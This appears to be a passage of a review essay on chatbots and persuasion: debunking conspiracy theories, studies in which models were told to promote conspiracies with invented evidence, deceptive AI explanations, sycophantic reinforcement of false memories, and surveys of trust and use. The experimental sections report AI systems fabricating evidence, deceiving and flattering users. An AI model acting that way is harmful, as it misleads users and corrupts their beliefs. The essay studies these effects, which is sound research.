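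Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. One of these reports is a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Such use alone doesn't show how many voters changed their minds.

A field trial could find out by waiting until people reply to a campaign, then randomly giving them either a chatbot that argues the campaign's case or one that discusses something neutral, and surveying both groups after the election. That would measure the effect on people who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot, while their friends, the news and the other side's advertisements are also influencing them. Comparing everyone a campaign contacts with everyone it leaves alone would be very inefficient. If 1% of people reply and the chatbot persuades 5% of those, it changes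 one mind for every 2,000 people contacted, which is almost impossible to detect.

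## Does the truth persuade better than falsehood?

Chatbots that argue a case persuade people largely by giving them information, and some of that information is wrong. If people could tell good evidence from bad, a chatbot arguing for something true should be more persuasive than one arguing for something false. The most direct tests of this use conspiracy theories. When chatbots were free to invent evidence, those arguing for the theories raised belief, on average, about as much as those arguing against them lowered it. The truth did better when someone checked the chatbot's claims afterwards, and when the chatbot kept to accurate claims.

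### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have thought that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy a need, such as feeling in control, and that evidence therefore does little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested a simpler explanation. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and a general rebuttal may never address the points that convinced them.

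In two experiments, the researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model over about eight minutes. With some participants, the model argued against the theory and responded to their evidence. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with it, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

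Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Even people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world lowered their belief by about 6 points.

The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again 10 days and two months later, and found no significant rebound. This is surprising, because most of the effect of a political conversation with a chatbot fades within months. One possible reason is that someone who has learned why a piece of evidence is weak can use that knowledge whenever the evidence comes up again, while people hear new political arguments every week.

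The chatbot's claims were also mostly true. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied their screening rules consistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September, covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The corrected data still show belief falling by about 20% for two months, though the point estimates above come from the original data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments.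 Their work is especially useful because the original researchers took part in most of the other replications.

Those replications cover some of the most stubborn theories. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that people believed such theories less after a brief conversation with a chatbot. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election (*Dialogues on Democracy*, 2026). A conversation about the claim they endorsed lowered their confidence in it more than a plain statement that it was incorrect.

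The chatbot's persuasive effect seems to come mostly from the evidence it presents. *Just the facts* (2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The effect survived most of the changes and disappeared only when the chatbot had to persuade people without offering counterevidence. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human, so people don't seem to have changed their minds merely because they defer to machines.

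### Theories about events still unfolding

A model arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of published rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested what happens when few facts are available. They recruited people who suspected a conspiracy shortly after two American shootings: the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life (472 people) and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Some discussed their suspicions with a version of Google's Gemini that argued against them, others read a list of 15 facts about the event, and others debated cats and dogs with the chatbot.

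In both experiments, the conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the debate about pets did, roughly half the effect on older theories. It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did, so replying to a person's own reasons had an effect beyond that of the facts alone.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older theories. It relied more on urging caution, recommending credible sources and asking what would support or challenge the person's suspicions. These responses are sensible, but they would work equally well against a suspicion that later turned out to be right, because a week after a real plot, nobody might have found proof of it yet.

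The 2024 experiments don't show whether chatbots also talk people out of true theories, because only 1.2% of participants named one that was clearly true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. Their belief rose slightly, but the group was so small that the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

In 34 conversations, the model also wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Anyone in the study would have recognized this error, but they might not have noticed a similar one about the gunman's background.

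Weak evidence suggests that these conversations make people more sceptical of later theories. Two months after the first attempt, a second gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, however, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later.

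### Arguing for the conspiracy

These results could mean that the truth has an advantage, or only that chatbots are persuasive whichever side they take. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for or against it. Using undecided people keeps the comparison fair, because a firm believer has little room to become more convinced. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the chatbot arguing against the theory was nearly always on the accurate side.

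The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and permission to invent evidence. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

People also thought more highly of the chatbot that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.1 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They also rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and thought it no more biased. Their trust in AI rose slightly more. Most of them had probably already heard the official account, while the invented evidence would have been new to them. The misleading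 chatbot also supported an idea they found partly credible.

The average effects were equal, but debunking changed more people's beliefs by a large amount. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting the theory moved only 7% that far. The misleading chatbot persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, and the accurate one persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

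True arguments also held up better than false ones when people were told what the chatbot had got wrong. After each misleading conversation, the researchers told people that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99% after the misleading conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. In the fourth experiment, people whose chatbot had argued against the theory went through the same check, and their belief stayed low.

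The researchers had an ethical duty to correct the falsehoods at once, so they could not measure how long the increase in belief would have lasted. It might have faded in a week or persisted for two months, as the effect of debunking did. Outside a study, few people learn within minutes that a chatbot has misled them.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but promoting the theory raised it by only 4.55.

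Part of this drop occurred because the model did not really argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points. In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory, and belief still rose by nearly 8 points, about two-thirds of the effect it had without the instruction.

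The researchers added the instruction and withdrew the permission to invent evidence at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. They also compared people recruited for separate experiments, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average. But debunking worked about equally well in all three groups, so the age difference probably doesn't explain why promotion became so much weaker.

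The remaining effect came mostly from true statements. With the instruction, only 6% of the claims supporting the theory were clearly false, compared with 23% without it. As with the five true facts about a useless supplement, a selection of accurate facts can still mislead, and checking each fact separately would not reveal the problem. A model could say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain and have run secret experiments on their citizens. Both are true, but neither is evidence that the trails behind airliners are part of a plot.

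In the most accurate quarter of the ordinary model's conversations, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average across all its conversations, so removing false claims can't be the whole remedy. The instruction may have helped partly because the model gave more context or a less one-sided account, though the researchers did not test this.

### Four models, four responses

The fourth experiment tested whether newer models would promote conspiracy theories with their normal safeguards in place. The researchers again allowed them to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

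| Model | Argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% of conversations | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%, so the instruction to promote conspiracies made people believe them less. This looks like a stronger form of the accuracy instruction, except that OpenAI had built the behaviour into the model. The other three companies' models mostly followed the instruction to promote conspiracies. Of those three, Claude raised belief the most and made the smallest share of false claims, which is another sign that a chatbot doesn't need to lie constantly to mislead people.

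Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. Promoting the theory had much less effect. The proportion who would post in support rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and did not detectably change with Gemini.

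Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Many first posts also already leaned towards the theory, since people had picked one they found partly credible, and this may have left less room for the misleading chatbot to produce new supporters. Nobody published a post, so the experiment measured what people expected to do.

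Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views, religiosity and age made no detectable difference. Frequent users may have learned to discount what a chatbot tells them, or people who are hard to persuade may use chatbots more.

### False explanations

A chatbot can also mislead someone in a single reply. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people each saw 20 news headlines or trivia statements. They rated how true each one was, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

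False verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, falsehood was only as persuasive as the truth. One headline falsely reported that Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was only that the organisation had announced no such thing, while the deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Inventing vivid details about an event is often easier than finding vivid evidence that it never happened.

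But there are two reasons to doubt that deception has a general advantage. First, if someone already rates a true headline as true, an honest explanation can raise her rating only a little, while a deceptive one can lower it a lot. Second, some statements may be mislabelled. The paper's own example treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive, but black boxes are orange. If the experiment used the same labels, people who accepted that "deceptive" explanation were right to do so.

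The study's most useful finding is that explanations were less persuasive when their reasons did not support the verdict, even if the reasons were true. For instance, it doesn't follow that a news channel is planning to expand just because it supports Trump and has hired his former campaign manager. People can notice this gap without knowing anything about the channel. However, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected against deceptive explanations, because careful reasoning alone can't establish whether a factual claim is true, such as whether a bus tour took place.

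### False memories

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can be misled about events they have seen for themselves. They showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained false information. One was about a camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

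One group answered the questions in an online survey, and another answered them in a conversation with a scripted chatbot. A third group talked to an LLM instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, the LLM told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. A control group skipped this stage.

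In a memory test immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeable LLM gave false answers on 36% of the five points, compared with 27% for the scripted chatbot, 22% for the survey and 11% for the control group. They were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. A week later, their false memory rate was still 37%, but the gap had narrowed because the control group's rate had risen to 20%.

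The most informative comparison is with the scripted chatbot, which asked the same misleading questions without commenting on the answers. The LLM's feedback therefore added about 10 points. Some of that increase may have come from repeating the false detail rather than agreeing with it, since repetition alone makes statements seem truer. The study also didn't test a human interviewer, such as a police officer, who might do just as much damage by praising wrong answers.

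The false details came from the researchers' questions, and an ordinary chatbot would be unlikely to bring up a car. But users can supply false details themselves. Someone describing last month's argument with her brother may misremember who raised their voice first, and a sycophantic chatbot that builds on her version could make her surer of it. Unlike a person arguing about a conspiracy theory, she would have no reason to think anyone was trying to change her mind.

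### Users' judgment or the model's?

People's own judgment gives them some protection. They discount explanations that don't make sense, they are cautious about what they post, and they abandon many false beliefs when they hear a good rebuttal. But they can't verify a dozen unfamiliar claims in the middle of a conversation, and a chatbot's easy manner may discourage them from trying. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which people became less wary of a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Verification tools made people more sceptical.

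The model's behaviour made a larger difference in these experiments. Replacing a model that promoted conspiracy theories with one that refused to turned a rise in belief of around 20 points into a fall of 14, without users having to do anything. If truth and falsehood are about equally persuasive, what people believe depends heavily on how often chatbots take each side. With the effects from the first experiment, a chatbot that argued against a false theory in three conversations out of four and for it in the fourth would lower average belief by about 6 points. If it took each side half the time, belief would rise slightly.

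A company can tell its chatbot to be accurate, but a propagandist who sets up a chatbot will leave that instruction out. The model's developer can stop him by training it to refuse, unless he switches to a different model. Three of the four models in the last experiment would have worked well for him. Ordinary users face a smaller risk, because nobody has told their chatbot to promote conspiracies. But their choice of model matters too, because the models in the test that Hedrih described differed greatly in how often they ended up agreeing with a user who kept repeating a falsehood.

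Refusals are also only as reliable as the model's knowledge. The chatbot that denied Kirk's murder got a basic fact wrong while trying to correct people's beliefs. A model trained to oppose anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory would have argued against early reports that tobacco companies were hiding what they knew about smoking. In all of these conspiracy experiments, the researchers told the chatbot which side to take. A better test for ordinary use would give the chatbot obscure theories, half of them true, let it choose which side to argue, and measure whether people's beliefs move towards the truth on both the true and the false theories.

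## Has the public's knowledge or trust changed?

Experiments measure how chatbots affect their participants. To find out whether the public as a whole has changed, researchers have to ask similar samples the same questions year after year. Such surveys show that chatbot use has grown quickly and distrust has lessened somewhat. But no study seems to have shown that chatbots have made the public more or less knowledgeable.

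### How many people get information this way?

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In the United States, 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by Guskin and Schreier (2026) in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), who report the survey in *Americans and AI 2026*, changed the wording of the question, which may account for part of the rise. They also found that six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, so more people read AI answers than have used chatbots.

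Other surveys ask about particular subjects. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers news in dozens of countries. In the United States, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) asks about health, and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asks about information on the government. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks Americans whether they have ever used AI to research topics they are curious about.

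| Use of AI | Earlier | Latest | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, at least weekly | 7% (2025) | 10% (2026) | Reuters Institute |
| Health, at least monthly | 17% (2024) | 29% (2026) | KFF |
| Government, at least daily | 6% (2024) | 11% (2026) | AP-NORC |
| Researching topics, ever | 37% (2025) | 51% (2026) | Quinnipiac University |

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. Only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey call AI their main source, and Press Gazette reports that use for news is not rising in the UK or the US. People who follow the news closely are the most likely to use chatbots for it, so most of them have other sources to compare the answers with. When Americans wanted to check a story about the 2026 midterm elections, 37% went first to a search engine and 4% to a chatbot.

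### Is trust rising?

AP-NORC has asked Americans three times how confident they are that information from chatbots or AI search results is reliable and factual. The share with little or no confidence was 61% in 2023, 64% in 2024 and 49% in 2026. Most of the recent gain was in the share who are "somewhat" confident, which rose from 30% to 41%. Only 9% are very or extremely confident.

Quinnipiac University found no such change. The share of Americans who thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026. Both results could be right if trust grew mainly before April 2025, or if people have become less dismissive of AI without coming to think it is usually right. Either way, Americans' trust in AI has not grown nearly as fast as their use of it.

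Trust also varies with the subject. Only 7% of Americans place a lot of trust in chatbots for information about the government, the lowest figure among the 15 sources AP-NORC listed. But in a March poll by KFF (2026), 69% of people who had used AI for advice about their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, compared with 18% of people who hadn't. The Reuters Institute found a similar gap for news, with trust at 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users.

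People may come to trust chatbots by using them, or they may use them because they already trust them. A rough calculation suggests that growing use can't fully explain the 15-point rise in the share of Americans who were at least somewhat confident in AP-NORC's polls. The share who have used a chatbot rose by 16 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. Even if starting to use one raised trust by KFF's full 51 points, the national figure would rise by only about 8 points. Some people who already used chatbots, or who still don't, must also have become more confident.

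Following the same people over time separates these explanations better. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students before they used GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, and twice afterwards. The share who said their trust had fallen was 17% after their first use and 37% after extended use. This fits the idea that people become wary sooner where mistakes are easy to notice, as in code. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), people's ratings of AI's reliability rose over three rounds of surveys.

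*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more, while those who said they understood LLMs better trusted it less. Because this was a single survey, it can't show whether use or understanding changed anyone's trust.

Frequent users are also more confident in their own judgment. In KFF's poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly thought they could tell true from false health information in its answers, compared with 51% of everyone else. KFF did not test whether they could tell the difference, but most people in the planted-error experiments could not.

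### Do people check as much as they say?

In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them, and a third said they always or often clicked the links. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which tracked people's browsing in 2025, found that people very rarely clicked on a source cited in an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one.

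In an experiment described in ProMarket, researchers had over 1,000 people install a browser extension in early 2026 that left Google's summaries in place for some and removed them for others. Over two weeks, a summary reduced clicks to other websites by 39.8%. This rules out the possibility that people click less only because Google shows summaries mostly for simple questions that need no further reading. The summaries lead people to read fewer sources, as Spennemann feared, although this matters little when someone only wants a simple fact, such as a film's running time.

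Chatbot users check sources more often than one widely quoted comparison suggests. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people always or often click through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines. Those percentages include people who never use either for news. Only 9% of the sample used chatbots for news, so over two-fifths of those users always or often click through, by their own account. People who click through from chatbots are also more likely than search users to say they want to verify the story. But a third of people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot itself to judge how reliable a source is.

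People can check AI health advice by asking a doctor. In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later consulted one, though some presumably wanted treatment rather than a second opinion. Young adults were less likely to follow up with a doctor. Among all Americans aged 18 to 29, 36% had used AI for physical health advice and 21% had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards, so more than half of the users in that age group did not follow up.

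People who find a chatbot's answers helpful have little reason to check them. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health consider the information at least somewhat helpful. But a wrong answer can also seem helpful, and many people doubt they could tell it was wrong. In AP-NORC's survey, 35% of Americans said it was easy to get reliable information from AI, but only 20% said it was easy to verify its accuracy.

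### Does the public know less?

Asking people whether they feel informed is a poor way to find out whether chatbots have changed what they know, because someone who has absorbed a false belief from a chatbot would probably say that it helps keep them informed. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, three in ten Americans said that chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% said that chatbots make them less informed.

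Repeated questions with known answers are more useful, and KFF asks some about vaccines. In its latest poll on vaccine myths, KFF (2026) found that 35% of people who use AI for health advice at least weekly think it is probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of people who never use AI for health advice. The link between using AI for health advice and believing such myths remained after KFF adjusted for age, education, race and political party. But KFF did not adjust for distrust of doctors, which may lead people both to use chatbots and to believe vaccine myths.

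Belief in these myths hasn't grown consistently, though it should have if chatbots were spreading them widely. The share of Americans who call the autism claim definitely false has barely changed. More people now reject the claim that mRNA vaccines alter DNA (31%, up from 24% in April 2025), but fewer reject the claim that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus (39%, down from 47% in June 2023).

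These trends don't rule out an effect from chatbots either, because the polls are too imprecise. About 20% of adults use AI for health at least weekly. Even if none of them did so in 2023 and AI caused the entire 15-point gap in belief about autism, national belief would have risen by only 3 points, which is the poll's margin of error.

Falling test scores and growing political hostility are even weaker evidence of chatbots' effects. In many countries, test scores were already falling before ChatGPT existed, and the pandemic had closed schools. Political events can also move opinion far more than a new source of information is likely to. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% to 41%, while the Republican share rose from 26% to 49%, according to AP-NORC (2026). The obvious reason is that a Republican president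 had replaced a Democratic one. Trust in news has fallen to 37% worldwide, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, according to the University of Oxford, but few people get much news from chatbots.

Causation can also run in the other direction, from political events to how people use chatbots. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined conversations with AI around the 2024 US presidential election. When the result came in, people brought up politics more, and American users expressed more hostility towards the other side. A researcher who saw only that heavy chatbot use coincided with hostile language might have blamed the chatbot for the hostility.

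*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political comments on Reddit became more polarised after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers found no such change when they repeated the analysis with other launch dates, so a long-running trend is less likely to be the cause. But ChatGPT launched three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections, which could also have affected the comments. The paper also warns that its results concern what people posted, not what they believed. Someone who asks ChatGPT to sharpen a comment may post a more extreme version of an opinion that hasn't changed.

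### Bans and staggered releases

A sudden change in access to chatbots would give better evidence if it affected some people and not others. This happened in Italy on 31 March 2023, when the government banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the activity of software developers in Italy, France and Portugal. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell sharply after the ban but soon recovered, as Italians found ways around the ban.

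Both studies measured work. No study seems to have used a ban, an outage or a staggered release to estimate how chatbots affect public knowledge or belief. The Italian ban would have been a weak test anyway, because it lasted only about a month, many people evaded it, and few had been using ChatGPT for long.

France offers a better opportunity because, as of March 2026, it was the only country the Reuters Institute surveys where Google had not introduced its AI summaries. Researchers could give the same quiz to people in France and to French speakers in a neighbouring country, before and after Google introduces them in France. If the summaries affect knowledge, the gap between the two groups should change. But researchers would need about 20,000 people in each country in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2 percentage points in the share of people who answer a question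 correctly. A long quiz, or testing the same people twice, would reduce that number.

### Would everyone end up thinking alike?

Some theories predict harm that surveys of individual users would not reveal. In 2024, Andrew Peterson proposed one that he called "knowledge collapse". LLMs tend to produce common ideas and leave out rare ones. If people rely on LLMs because they are easier to use than other sources, unusual knowledge may drop out of circulation, and later generations may not realise it existed. For example, a doctor who asks about treatments for insomnia might hear about the usual five and never learn of a sixth that suits a few patients. People in Peterson's model can prevent this by seeking out more varied sources, so knowledge collapses only if they underestimate the value of rare knowledge.

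In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, good AI advice leads people to produce less shared knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* adds that AI advice gets worse as this shared knowledge shrinks, because AI systems learn from it too. The model depends on people cutting their effort sharply, and the fall of almost 40% in clicks shows that they do cut one kind of effort. But reading a website adds nothing to what society knows, so a better test would count contributions that do, such as published case reports or answers on public forums.

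Similar answers could also do harm by leading people to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 doctors each look up a dose. If they use different sources and each has a 20% chance of error, about 80 will be right and can correct the others. If they all ask a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each doctor is more likely to be right, but one time in ten all 100 are wrong and nobody notices. This assumes that the chatbot gives everyone the same answer and that they consult nothing else.

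Other critics fear the opposite. Hicham Yezza, a data scientist at the BBC, told SEE Check, a fact-checking site, that if everyone gets news from a personal assistant, people will no longer share an understanding of what has happened. A large experiment at *The Washington Post* is relevant to both fears.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 people who searched a newspaper's website in October and November 2024. Some saw only ordinary search results, while others also saw an AI answer above them that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. The researchers sorted the articles by topic and counted the most widely read quarter of topics as shared.

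With AI answers, the proportion of readers who encountered any shared topic rose from 37% to 55%. Among people who saw at least two articles or answers, the average reader's consumption spread over about 5.6 topics instead of 4.6, and the ten most popular topics made up 37% of consumption instead of 41%. So readers had more in common and also ranged more widely, the opposite of what both groups of critics predict.

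However, the researchers counted every AI answer that appeared on the screen as read. When they counted only the articles people opened, the proportion who encountered a shared topic was slightly lower with AI answers (35%) than without them (37%). The main result therefore depends on people having read the answers. People with AI answers searched more often and took in about 6% more article content, so the answers did not reduce reading overall. But everyone in the study was already on a newspaper's website, and every answer drew on that newspaper's journalism.

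The experiment also measured the range of topics rather than the range of opinions. A reader could learn about ten topics instead of five and still get the same view of each as everyone else. The best evidence on whether views converge is still Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which an ordinary chatbot made people's decisions more alike.

### How an invented disease entered the literature

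*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) offers another theory, a feedback loop between people's skills, LLMs' skills and the quality of the shared written archive that both learn from. If people become less skilled, they contribute worse material. LLMs trained on that material then give worse answers, which makes people even less skilled. The loop does lasting damage only if bad material enters the archive faster than people remove it.

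Fake research can introduce errors into chatbot answers, as a case reported by *Nature* shows. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanović Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a skin condition called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing the eyes. According to Futurism, the team posted two fake studies on a preprint server, a site for papers that no journal has reviewed. Within weeks, chatbots including Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real.

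The studies were full of clues that they were fake. SEE Check, which interviewed Osmanović Thunström, reports that the fictional authors worked at a "Department of Advanced Human Trickery" and that the first paragraph said the disease did not exist. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India nevertheless cited the studies as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper.

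Osmanović Thunström thinks the researchers probably asked an AI for rare conditions to include, then checked that the reference looked legitimate without reading it. This is plausible, but it is her guess. They could also have found the fake studies with a search engine, and academics cited papers they hadn't read long before chatbots existed. The case does show that chatbots can pick up a planted falsehood from two unreviewed papers, and that an absurd source can get past authors, reviewers and editors.

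If nobody had exposed the hoax, other papers might have cited the one in *Cureus*. Careful readers, and any models trained on those papers, would then have had several apparently independent sources for bixonimania. Checking whether sources agree, one of the tests Magnus discusses, would have made the disease look more credible. People learned of this error because its inventors knew the disease was fake and said so, whereas nobody knows from the start that a chatbot's accidental fabrication is false.

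One hoax can't show how often this happens. Researchers could find out by randomly sampling papers published before and after ChatGPT's release and checking whether the works cited exist and support the claims they are cited for. They would also need to record how long each error lasted before someone corrected it, because a rise in errors would do much less harm if corrections also sped up.
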